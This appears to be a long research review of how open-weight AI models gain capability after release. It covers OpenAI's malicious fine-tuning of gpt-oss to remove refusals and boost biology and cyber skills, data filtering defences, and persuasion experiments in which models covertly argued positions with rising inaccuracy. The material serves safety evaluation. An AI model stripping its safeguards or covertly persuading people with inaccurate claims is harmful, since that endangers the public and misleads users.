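Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, offers a possible reason. Early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 improved with extra computing only up to about the amount they had used per task in training. A model trained with at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning gained nothing from using a million. Tillman argues that developers have learned only within the past year, and perhaps only in some domains, to make models that keep improving far beyond the amount used in training. Outsiders can't easily check this, because developers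 don't publish that amount. If Tillman is right, a computing budget large enough to measure an older model's full ability may be far too small for its successor.

The necessary budget may reach a billion tokens. AISI gives the example of MirrorCode, an Epoch AI test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. A recent model used up to that many tokens to make progress that earlier models could not, on work that would have taken a human engineer weeks. As tokens get cheaper, more people will be able to afford runs of this size on models that are already public.

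Newer models do better on average, but they do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test set. AISI does not identify these tasks in its post, so it is unclear whether they share a domain or a kind of failure. A tester who tries only the newest model could miss a dangerous task that an older model, already in public use, can complete.

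## Fine-tuning experiments on open-weight models in biology and cyber

Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can fine-tune it without the developer's knowledge. In 2025 OpenAI trained one of its own models as an attacker might, using similar methods for biology and cyber, and the model improved more in biology. Most of the improvement in biology came from ending refusals and from web browsing, so the result is weak evidence that biological skill is easier to add than hacking skill.

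### Willingness and ability

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, malicious users can fine-tune a model to undo its safety training or to make it better at a harmful task. Undoing the safety training lets users access abilities the model already has, while training on the task itself may add new ones.

Both effects raise a test score. Suppose a model refuses a share r of the questions in a test and answers a share a of the others correctly, so that its score is (1 − r)a. If fine-tuning changes these shares to r′ and a′, the gain in score is:

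gain = (r − r′) · a + (1 − r′) · (a′ − a)

The first term is the gain from willingness and the second is the gain from ability. For example, a model might refuse every question but be able to get 30% right if it answered. After fine-tuning, it refuses nothing and gets 35% right. Its score has risen by 35 points, but 30 of them come from willingness. An attacker with a good jailbreak (a prompt that gets around refusals) could have gained those 30 points without any training.

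Before releasing a model, a developer can measure the gain from greater willingness by testing a version that doesn't refuse. To measure the gain in ability, the developer has to try to teach the model more.

Some common measures do not separate the two effects. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), which compares defences against malicious fine-tuning, uses "harmful loss", a measure of how badly a model predicts compliant answers to harmful requests. This loss can fall because the model has become willing to give such answers or because it has learned what they contain. The paper notes that an attacker needs a model that complies and is still competent, so a defence works if it prevents either compliance or competence.

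### How OpenAI attacked its own model

Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make a near-final checkpoint as dangerous as they could. They called this malicious fine-tuning (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

The researchers imagined an attacker who could not train a comparable model from scratch but had technical skill, good training software, the means to collect specialist data, and millions of dollars for computing time. They used OpenAI's own system for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success, and few criminals would have a system as good.

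The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and with mild tuning of the training settings, the model kept its general abilities, including its score on graduate-level science questions. The team tested this version separately from those with further training, which helps distinguish the model's willingness to comply from its ability.

The team then trained one version for biology and another for cyber to see whether either would reach the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous abilities. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

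### Results in biology

For biology, gpt-oss learned to alternate between reasoning and searching the web. The training data combined public and internal biology questions with the browsing tasks OpenAI had used for its Deep Research product. In early experiments, the model lagged furthest behind experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols, so the team had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to find them.

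The table shows how the fine-tuned model did on four tests. The expert scores come from both the paper and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test | What it covers | Expert score | Fine-tuned model against experts | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about biological threats | About 20% | Higher | Lower |
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how, multiple choice | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | Between the two | One point higher |
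| ProtocolQA | Errors in published protocols | 42% (median) | Lower | Lower |
| TroubleshootingBench | Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Lower | Lower |

The largest change was on Gryphon Free Response, where the released model scored zero because it always refused. That score does not measure what the model knew, so the rise from zero to above the expert score greatly overstates the gain in ability. The other tests consist mostly of harmless questions that stand in for dangerous work. The model rarely refused those, so its gains there must have a cause other than fewer refusals.

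Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology improvement to the anti-refusal training and the browsing tool, and less of it to the specialist biology data. Some of the browsing gain may not have required fine-tuning, since the released gpt-oss could already use a browser. The model did not reach the expert level on protocol errors, even with training data aimed at them.

The one-point lead over o3 is too small to matter, and in the gpt-oss model card, which covers the final release, o3 leads on that test too. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the High level. SecureBio, a biological-risk non-profit, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

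Other open-weight models were close behind. The fine-tuned model did about as well as Kimi K2 on Tacit Knowledge and slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 on ProtocolQA. On Gryphon Free Response, it was within the margin of error of those two models and Qwen 3 Thinking. It clearly beat all three on TroubleshootingBench, but so did gpt-oss before the hostile training. The team did not fine-tune the other models, so the comparison understates how dangerous someone could make them.

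OpenAI concluded that the release would add little to the biological risk from models already available. Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying on that comparison alone, because a series of releases could each add only a little risk over the last but together bring open-weight models to a high level of risk.

The researchers also tried using more computation when running the model, by having several copies answer each Tacit Knowledge question independently and taking the most common answer. Adding more copies did not improve the score. Voting can correct occasional errors, but it can't supply a fact that most of the copies lack. This was a single multiple-choice test, so it does not rule out gains from longer searches or from checking answers against the literature.

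### Results in cyber

For cyber, the team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag puzzles in a terminal with security tools installed. The model could browse the web, except for sites that contained solutions. The team held back a set of professional-level puzzles for the final test and used Cybench to decide when to stop training.

On the professional puzzles, the fine-tuned model's pass@12 was slightly higher than the original's, but the difference was within the margin of error. According to the gpt-oss model card, the fine-tuned model was three percentage points behind o3.

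OpenAI also tested the models on five simulated networks, and no model completed any of them without hints, either before or after training. This is weak evidence that training had no effect. OpenAI ran each test 30 times, and a model that succeeds on 9% of runs would still fail all 30 about 6% of the time.

The biology gain came mainly from greater willingness to answer and from browsing, and neither helped much in cyber. The original model never refused the cyber tasks, so its willingness could not rise. The fine-tuned model did not try to browse in 74% of attempts, and it found helpful information in only 4%. It failed mostly because of general weaknesses as an agent, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools or dropping a promising approach too soon. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on agentic work before release.

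Three other methods did little to close the gap with o3:

- **Supervised fine-tuning.** The team trained the model to imitate successful solutions by a forerunner of o3, with no improvement. Rewriting the solutions in gpt-oss's own words did not help either.
- **A selection scaffold.** At each step the model proposed several actions and then picked the best. This produced only a minor gain.
- **More attempts.** The team estimated that solving 75% of the professional puzzles would take 367 attempts at each, about 30 times as many as in the standard score.

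None of these methods added more than four percentage points. The estimate of 367 attempts comes from a modified version of the retry formula:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here α accounts for similarity between attempts. Wallace and colleagues think a well-funded attacker could make hundreds of attempts offline, but probably not on a live system.

The small scaffold gain is consistent with the much larger ones other researchers found in cyber, because OpenAI tested only a simple way of choosing the next action, while Wang and colleagues built a team of agents with expert notes. Wallace and colleagues list their basic scaffolds as a limitation and cite earlier work in which dividing a task among several agents improved results.

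### What one model from 2025 can show

The same team used the same training system on the same model in both domains, and biology improved more than cyber. This is a counterexample to the claim that cyber and autonomy always gain the most after release. However, the gains reflect changes in the model's willingness to answer as well as its ability. Without the gains from ending refusals and from browsing, the difference between the domains may be small.

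Gpt-oss's limited room for improvement could explain much of the result. OpenAI had trained it thoroughly as a coding agent before release, and training on 264 more puzzles added little. Wei and colleagues' Qwen model, by contrast, improved on school-level puzzles after training on its own solutions. An open-weight model with less agent training before release might gain far more in cyber than gpt-oss did.

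The training data, which Wallace and colleagues describe as small and incomplete, also limits the conclusion in both domains. The cyber data covered cryptography puzzles well but contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. An attacker with a large collection of such flaws might teach the model something it could not learn from the puzzles.

The study provides no comparison for autonomy. OpenAI left out AI self-improvement, the third category in its framework, because gpt-oss was far from the High level and the team thought incremental fine-tuning was unlikely to improve its agent skills much. The model's original training had already included many software and research problems. The prediction is reasonable, and the weak cyber result supports it, but the team did not test it.

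### METR's review of the method

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method. They submitted 22 recommendations, and the gpt-oss model card lists 11 that OpenAI acted on, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers marked as urgent. METR made 17 of the recommendations, six of them urgent. METR first reviewed an early draft in which OpenAI had tried the method on its o4-mini model, so its advice could still change the gpt-oss runs.

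METR paid particular attention to ProtocolQA, the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests at the time on which o3 had not beaten the experts. A model's score on it could therefore determine whether the model counted as High. METR asked for more checks on the test and for training data that resembled it more closely. OpenAI fixed a fault that had made scores too high, retested all the models, and added the protocols with planted errors. The model's failure to reach the expert level is stronger evidence because it came after these changes.

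METR considers five of its urgent recommendations implemented and the sixth only partly addressed. The sixth asked OpenAI to define clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not disclose them or explain how it chose them. As a result, outsiders cannot check how close the model came to the High level, although they can compare it with o3 and with experts.

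OpenAI also did not use best-of-several scaffolding in every test, because it expected little further gain. The results are therefore less of a worst case than the study's title suggests.

The review had a narrow scope. Recommendations had to be feasible within 14 working days, and METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. METR also notes that OpenAI did not ask about attackers with more resources than the study assumed. For example, a biology company could retrain the model heavily for its own research and publish the result, which others could then train further. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. At OpenAI's request, it removed a comparison with the confidential draft, but it says its conclusions did not change.

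### Leaving hazardous text out of the original training

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, so a little fine-tuning can expose it. A developer can instead remove hazardous text from the pretraining data. The main question is then how much data and computing an attacker needs to teach the model the missing material.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with about 7 billion weights from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on such text. The models still resisted after 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood. The filtering did not noticeably harm unrelated abilities.

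That is a large improvement on refusal training, but the attack was still cheap. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so 300 million tokens require about 1.3 × 10^19 operations. One H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed would need about nine hours, which costs around $40 at the prices Wei and colleagues assumed. Even a real run costing ten times as much would use a tiny fraction of the budget OpenAI assumed. The experiment does not show how well a filtered model would resist an attacker who spent a million dollars.

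Filtering also does not stop a model from using information it finds elsewhere. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use the missing facts when the researchers put them in the prompt. A browser can also supply such facts, and browsing was one of the main sources of gpt-oss's improvement in biology. Filtering therefore protects best against an attacker who can't find the relevant documents.

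OpenAI's evidence on filtering looks less encouraging. It removed some hazardous text from the gpt-oss training data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. After both models had gone through anti-refusal training, gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which OpenAI had trained without that cut. Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers may therefore gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology text.

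The two results are compatible, because halving a dataset can leave at least one account of most facts, while a strict filter is meant to remove every account. The comparison with o4-mini tested only the halving. The gpt-oss team acknowledges that restoring the hazardous documents it filtered out might add more capability than its reinforcement learning did.

Filtering is probably less useful in cyber. The gpt-oss model failed there mainly because it managed its time and tools badly, and an ordinary coding agent also needs to manage these well. A developer could remove descriptions of particular attacks, but not the general programming ability that makes an agent useful for hacking.

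### Tests of open-weight models in 2026

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends that developers test adversarially fine-tuned versions of their models before release. It is unclear whether the developers of Mistral Large 4, Kimi K3 or Amazon's Ergo did so. Their announcements and the outside tests mainly cover what the models can do without adversarial fine-tuning.

Mistral came closest to OpenAI's approach. It previewed Large 4 on October 6, 2026, but held back the weights until the end of the month while security companies and state authorities tested a version with "reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities". Reducing moderation shows what the model can do when it doesn't refuse, but not how much capability an attacker could add through further training.

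When Mistral released the weights, it reported that the model refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests in ordinary use, the highest rate it had measured among open models. But OpenAI brought refusals close to zero with modest effort, so a high refusal rate is weak evidence of what an attacker could get from downloaded weights.

Refusals now matter more in cyber than they did for gpt-oss. According to Mistral, its preview scored 82% on a test of reproducing and then repairing a real software flaw, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task. If OpenAI repeated its experiment on an open-weight model that refused such work, ending the refusals could greatly raise the model's cyber score without teaching it any new skill. The larger gain in biology may therefore partly reflect which requests developers were teaching models to refuse in 2025.

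Amazon has published safety evaluations for other models, including Nova 2.0 Lite, which Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) assessed under the company's Frontier Model Safety Framework. The framework covers weapons of mass destruction and offensive hacking, among other risks. When Amazon (2026) introduced Ergo on December 1, it emphasised coding and office benchmarks and customers' freedom to adapt the model with their own data, which attackers can also do.

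Outside testers have examined Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports strong results on short technical tasks, including attacks on browsers and encryption. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes a simulation run by government agencies in which the model reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Such a test could show whether fine-tuning made the model better or worse, which was impossible on the networks where gpt-oss always scored zero.

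Kimi K3's size may put off some attackers. It has more than 20 times as many weights as gpt-oss-120b, so it is more expensive to run and train. The budget of millions of dollars that OpenAI assumed would therefore pay for much less training.

Thinking Machines, which released the open-weight model Inkling, takes up a broader version of the question behind *Deep Ignorance*. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes the company's research into whether dangerous abilities can be separated from general intelligence. The company also favours releasing models in stages, since nobody can recall weights once they are public.

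Mistral's training provides some evidence that further reinforcement learning can improve a capable agent. Mistral reported that its model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 28% to 41% after three weeks of this training. Amazon measured only 30.1% for Mistral Large 4 on the same benchmark, so some of the 13-point gain may come from differences in how the companies ran the test. Mistral also had its own data and computing cluster, and it was continuing an unfinished training programme. Even so, a gain of that size in three weeks is a reason to test OpenAI's assumption about agent skills on each new model.

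## Persuasion experiments with human participants

In experiments with tens of thousands of people, changes in prompts, training and reply length raised models' effect on political opinion by a quarter to a half. Changing someone's opinion in conversation doesn't require a command line or a long chain of actions, which suggests that such chains aren't the main source of post-release gains. Extra training for persuasion helped much less when a leading developer had already trained the model thoroughly.

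### How the experiments measured persuasion

The strongest evidence comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three survey experiments on Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, and collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 UK adults. They tested 19 models, from one with half a billion weights to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, on 707 political issues.

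Participants rated a policy on 0-to-100 scales before and after a chat, and explained their first rating in writing. The model had instructions to persuade them of a given position without revealing that aim. The chats averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The persuasive effect is the difference in final opinion between this group and a control group, in points on the 100-point scale. Most of the control group chatted with a model about something non-political, such as cats or dogs.

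The same model is more persuasive in conversation than in a single message. A chat with GPT-4o moved opinion by 8.8 points, while a 200-word message from it moved opinion by 6.1.

### Which changes made models more persuasive

The table compares the main changes that Hackenburg and colleagues tested. The first row is a prediction from their fitted curve, and the others are measured differences.

| Change | Models | Effect without it (points) | Points added | Relative gain |
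|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times more training compute | Frontier | 10.6 | 1.59 | 15% |
| A judge model picks each reply | Open-weight | 7.3 | 2.32 | 32% |
| A judge model picks each reply | Developer-trained | 9.8 | 0.63 | 6% |
| Fine-tuning on successful conversations | Open-weight | 7.3 | 0.26 | Not significant |
| Instruction to supply information | All | 8.3 | 2.29 | 27% |
| Personal data about the listener | All | 8.5 | 0.43 | 5% |

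Changing the prompt took far fewer resources than the other effective changes. The researchers compared a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible with seven more specific strategies. The best strategy was to lead with facts and evidence that the listener was unlikely to know. Two strategies from research on human persuasion did worse than the basic instruction. One appealed to the listener's moral values, and the other began by drawing out their views at length.

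Every method of personalisation the researchers tried added less than a point. In some versions, the model received the participant's initial rating and written explanation, along with details such as age, party and ideology.

The relative gains from the information prompt and from the judge on open-weight models are similar to AISI's in cyber, where two weeks of scaffold work raised success by less than 40%. A point of opinion change is not equivalent to a solved puzzle, but the similarity is enough to reject the idea that such work improves performance only on agentic tasks.

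Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the best model, prompt, training and personalisation would have an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. Among people who had initially disagreed, the estimate was 26.1 points. Part of the increase over the average condition comes from choosing a better model, so not all of it is a post-release gain.

### How the judge model works

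The judge is a reward model trained to predict how much a conversation will change someone's opinion. The researchers made it by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations from their first experiment. They cut each conversation off at every turn so that the judge learned to predict the final change of opinion from an unfinished chat. They also trained it to predict the listener's next message and ratings of the conversation, which kept it from fitting too closely to the change of opinion.

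In later experiments, the persuading model wrote 12 or 20 possible replies at each turn. The judge scored them all, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. The persuading model's weights did not change.

The judge raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, from 5.9 to 9.0 points, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which scored about 8.6. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems. However, their own system needed tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants and a fine-tuned GPT-4o to judge every reply.

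Fine-tuning the persuading model directly did not work. The researchers selected about 9,000 conversations that had shifted opinion more than expected from the participant's background and starting view, and trained the open-weight models to imitate them. This may have failed because a single person's change of mind is a noisy signal, so many of the selected conversations probably succeeded through luck rather than skill. The judge was trained on failures as well as successes, and on six times as many conversations.

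### Why developers' models gained less

On models that OpenAI and xAI had already trained for general use, the judge added only 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which leaves the judge less to choose from. If true effects and scores follow bell curves, as in the earlier example of choosing among drafts, the gain from one choice is:

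gain = r · σ · m

Here r is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true effects, σ is the standard deviation of the true effects, and m depends on the number of candidates (about 1.63 for 12 and 1.87 for 20). If all the candidates are equally persuasive, σ is zero and even a perfect judge adds nothing.

The gain in the third experiment was 0.80 points, against 2.32 for the open-weight models. The third experiment used 20 candidates instead of 12, which should have increased the gain by about 15%, so by this formula r · σ was only about 30% as large. The replies may have been more alike, as the researchers suggest, or the judge may have been worse at ranking them.

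A limit on how much listeners can change their views is a less likely explanation. In the third experiment, the judge added 1.3 points to GPT-4.5 and 1.0 to the newer GPT-4o, the two most persuasive models, but only 0.3 to the older GPT-4o and 0.6 to Grok-3. These differences could be due to chance, but such a limit would have produced smaller gains for the most persuasive models.

A judge could probably add more than this result shows. The judge chose only among replies to the same prompt, and replies written with different strategies would have varied more. The researchers also did not use the judge's scores as rewards for training the persuading model.

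### Two versions of GPT-4o

OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o changed its persuasiveness more than the judge did. The August 6, 2024 version moved opinion by 8.6 points, and the March 27, 2025 version moved it by 11.8. The gap between versions was 3.15 points without the judge and 3.5 points when results with and without the judge were combined. The fitted curve predicts that training a frontier model with a hundred times more compute would add 3.19 points.

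Hackenburg and colleagues treat the two versions as equal in scale and attribute the gap to OpenAI's later training, whose details they could not see. A safety test of the August version would have understated the March version's effect by more than a quarter, even though both had the same product name. The March version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are thought to be much larger.

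### Converting the gain into training compute

The study allows a rough estimate of the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow for the same improvement. Among open-weight models that the researchers had given identical chat training, each tenfold increase in compute added 1.83 points. The judge added 2.32 points, so:

compute-equivalent gain = 10^(2.32 / 1.83) ≈ 19

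This falls within the range of 5 to 20 that Epoch AI reported for other techniques, but small changes in the inputs produce very different answers.

| Improvement | Points added | Points per tenfold compute | Equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, average of two open-weight models | 2.32 | 1.83 (open-weight models) | 19 |
| Judge, average of two open-weight models | 2.32 | 1.59 (all models) | 29 |
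| Judge, Llama-3.1-8B only | 3.04 | 1.83 (open-weight models) | 46 |
| Newer GPT-4o | 3.50 | 1.83 (open-weight models) | 82 |
| Newer GPT-4o | 3.50 | 0.32 (developer-trained models) | about 90 billion |

The last row is absurd because compute had no reliable effect among developer-trained models. Even the figure of 19 could be as low as 7 or as high as 86 if both inputs are at the ends of their 95% intervals.

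The gain can also be estimated without the fitted curve by comparing two models directly. In the same experiment, Llama-3.1-8B scored 9.0 with the judge and Llama-3.1-405B scored 7.6 without it. The larger model took about 50 times as much compute to train, which suggests that the judge helped the smaller model at least as much as a 50-fold increase in training compute would. But the larger model had scored 8.7 in the first experiment, almost as high as the smaller model with the judge.

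Both methods also leave out the compute used to train the judge, GPT-4o, so the figure of 19 does not count everything needed to produce the gain. By the estimates the researchers used, training GPT-4o took about as much compute as training Llama-3.1-405B, so the small model and its judge together required at least about as much training compute as the large model they beat. Someone who can rent GPT-4o cheaply still gets the benefit.

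### More claims and more errors

Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. Its accuracy scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Overall, 81% of the claims were mostly accurate, but several of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate:

- Under the information prompt, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts.
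- The newer GPT-4o's accuracy rate was about 12.5 percentage points lower than the older version's.
- The judge lowered the open-weight models' accuracy rate by 2.2 points.
- In the most persuasive combination of changes, 30% of claims were inaccurate, against 16% on average.

The errors themselves do not seem to make models more persuasive. When the researchers told Llama-3.1-405B to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Models appear to persuade by making many claims, and some become less accurate as they make more. Fine-tuning on successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points but had no significant effect on opinion.

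Across prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. The judge added only about 1.15 claims per conversation, which at that rate would account for 0.35 of its 2.32-point effect. It may also have picked more relevant claims or better wording.

### Whether the best prompt stays the best

The advantage of the information prompt did not carry over reliably to newer models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) used the same prompt in two experiments with 19,145 participants. The chatbots argued about the US minimum wage and university fees for illegal immigrants. The table shows how many percentage points each model added to the share of people on its side in the second experiment, which was run in November 2025. These figures are not comparable with points on an opinion scale.

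| Model | Plain instruction to persuade | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

Most of these differences are within the margin of error. GPT-5's drop is harder to dismiss because GPT-4.1 also fell, from 17.1 to 12.7, in the first experiment. GPT-5 was the most persuasive of the four models with the plain instruction but the least persuasive with the information prompt. A tester who used only the prompt that had worked best on earlier models would have missed almost half of GPT-5's effect.

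Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5 urged people to take concrete steps, such as signing a petition, far more often under the plain instruction. People's opinions changed more in conversations where it did so more often. But a model may also suggest action more readily to someone whose opinion is already changing, so the correlation does not show that the suggestions caused the change.

Facts still seem essential for changing some beliefs. In two experiments with 2,193 participants, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, used AI conversations to reduce belief in conspiracy theories and changed one feature at a time. The effect persisted when they told participants that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the chat as a debate, or told the model to inform rather than persuade. It fell substantially only when they told the model to persuade without facts or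 reasoned argument. A single tailored message worked about as well as a conversation, unlike in the *Science* study. The two studies differ in topic and models, so the reason for this difference is unclear.

### Reply length and speed

Limiting how much a model can write may reduce its persuasiveness more than a poor prompt does. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI models beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points. The debaters took 95 seconds to write about 54 words per reply, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly.

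The researchers then limited the AI to about 51 words and 92 seconds per reply. Its effect fell by 4.2 points, and it only tied debaters who had trained against it. Lifting such a limit on a released chatbot could therefore add more persuasion than the judge did, at almost no cost. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it does not show how much each contributes.

Costello and colleagues found no substantial loss of persuasive effect when they roughly halved the length of replies. The larger loss here is compatible with that result, because cutting replies from 294 words to 51 removes more than four-fifths of the text. Long replies may contain more arguments than a listener needs, while very short ones leave out arguments that matter.

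### A contrary result on fine-tuning

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found that supervised fine-tuning does make a model more persuasive. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing, then on a collection of persuasive arguments. The second step raised the average change in opinion by 73%, from 0.103 to 0.178 on their scale. Further training on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments produced no significant additional gain.

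Differences in the starting models may explain much of the disagreement with the *Science* study. A model newly trained on conspiracy websites may write poor arguments, so fine-tuning could have restored ordinary skill instead of adding new skill. Hackenburg and colleagues started from models they had trained on 100,000 ordinary conversations.

The later study is also much smaller, with 835 participants who read fixed texts, and it was not preregistered. In it, GPT-4 was no more persuasive than a neutral text, which conflicts with the clear effects that similar models had in larger experiments. The study is a reason to keep testing fine-tuning, but it does not outweigh the null result from the *Science* study.

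### How much of the effect lasts

The *Science* team contacted some participants again after a month. The effect of a chat with GPT-4o had fallen from about 9 points to between 3 and 4, or 36% to 42% of its original size. The effect of a written message had halved, from 6.1 points to 3.0. In the experiment that compared the two directly, the chat's effect was by then only slightly larger, at 3.2 points compared with 3.0.

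The researchers did not follow up with the participants whose replies the judge had chosen. If the 2.32-point gain from the judge's choices faded at the same rate as the rest of the chat's effect, about 0.9 points would remain after a month. It could also disappear, as the advantage of conversation nearly did.

The participants were also paid. They could leave after two turns and most stayed much longer, but people may be less willing to discuss politics with a chatbot in their own time. Hackenburg and colleagues regard this reluctance as perhaps the most important limit on real-world influence. Weighting the sample to match the UK population by age, sex and education barely changed the results.

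Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. AI can therefore change what people do with their money, not just their survey answers, but the comparison doesn't measure how much a better prompt or more training would add.

There is much less evidence on tools and repeated contact. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book using either a conversational shopping agent or an ordinary search engine. The study compares two kinds of product, so it cannot show how much tools add to a fixed model. An AI persuader with memory of earlier conversations that talks to the same people over several weeks might build up a larger effect, or people might learn to discount what it says.

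## Chemistry and biology tests with tools, and laboratory trials

Specialist software raised a fixed model's score on chemistry tasks by 15 to 33 percentage points, about as much as a better scaffold adds in many cyber experiments. No published trial has measured whether such tools help people do laboratory work. The existing trials compare novices who have a model with novices who have only the internet. The largest found no clear difference between the two groups in how many people completed the work.

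### Answering questions

*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) tested models from late 2025 and early 2026 on more than 1,900 biology research tasks, with and without web search and code execution. Tools helped substantially with questions about research papers, patents and clinical trials, where the model has to find one particular document. Questions about databases and figures remained difficult even with tools. On the benchmark's leaderboard, which Edison Scientific runs, the best score is 91% on patents, 85% on papers and 45% on databases. For figures, the best score is 66% when the model receives the image and 43% when it must first find the paper.

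Tools also greatly improved models' work with DNA sequences, where one wrong letter can make an answer wrong. Laurent and colleagues think code execution caused the improvement, and they found that it narrowed the differences between models.

These results help explain the earlier findings that browsing accounted for much of gpt-oss's improvement in biology and that extra compute barely helped with AISI's health questions, which the models answered without tools.

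A search tool can also raise a score by finding the published answer. *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (2026), a benchmark of biological discovery, therefore lets models retrieve only literature from before its questions were collected. Refusals can lower scores. In one rerun of *LABBench2*, GPT-5.2 declined about 40% of the 14 questions on cloning (copying and joining DNA) on biosecurity grounds, so its low score there partly reflects unwillingness to answer.

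Models have little left to gain on some question sets. AISI found that the best models scored almost 90% higher than experts on troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Experts scored 44% in biology, which implies a model score of about 83%, so tools could add at most about 17 points.

### Design work on a computer

AISI has also tested whether agents can design plasmids, the circular pieces of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. The agent must identify the right sequences, retrieve them from online databases, join them in order and write the result to a file. It can use web search and software for analysing biological sequences. The easier version provides the sequences' database identifiers, but in the harder one the agent must work out which sequences it needs.

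Models learned to retrieve sequences even in the harder version, but those released up to October 2025 still struggled to produce a complete design. For example, they joined sequences in the wrong order. This is what one would expect if tools supply access but the model still has to plan the steps. AISI credits tool use with much of the progress, but it compared successive models that all had tools, so one can't tell from its results how much the tools added to any of them.

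In the RAND report *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that agents can handle initial interactions with specialised biological tools, which could reduce the expertise a person needs to use them. They recommend targeted tests of whether agents can also carry out design work.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Crucible*, made a cleaner comparison in chemistry. They ran 14 models on 1,078 tasks such as designing molecules, planning their synthesis and identifying compounds from measurements. Each model worked in a simple loop of reasoning and acting, with 75 specialist tools and a few general ones, including Python. The researchers then repeated the tasks with every tool disabled. The table shows the share of available credit that five of the models earned.

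| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 14.8% | 30.2% | 15.4 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 19.4% | 38.9% | 19.5 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 12.9% | 40.4% | 27.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21.2% | 54.0% | 32.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 23.9% | 54.5% | 30.6 |

With tools, the average across all 14 models rose from 19% to 44%. Gemma-4-26B moved from last place to ninth, so a tester who used only the bare models would have ranked it much too low.

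Of the 1,078 tasks, 70 are impossible without tools. In some of these the agent must choose experiments and see their results, and in the others it must run a simulation and save the output. These 70 tasks account for at most 3 of GLM-5.3's 31 points.

A more serious limitation is that Liu and colleagues removed Python along with the specialist software. Most current models already come with a way to run code, so adding chemistry programs after release might gain much less than 31 points, and the experiment can't show how much less.

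Stronger models generally gained more from the tools, whereas in *LABBench2* tools narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker models on DNA sequence questions. The tasks may explain the difference. A short program can often answer a question about a sequence, and most models can write one. A chemistry calculation also requires a suitable method and settings, and the software often finishes even when these are wrong.

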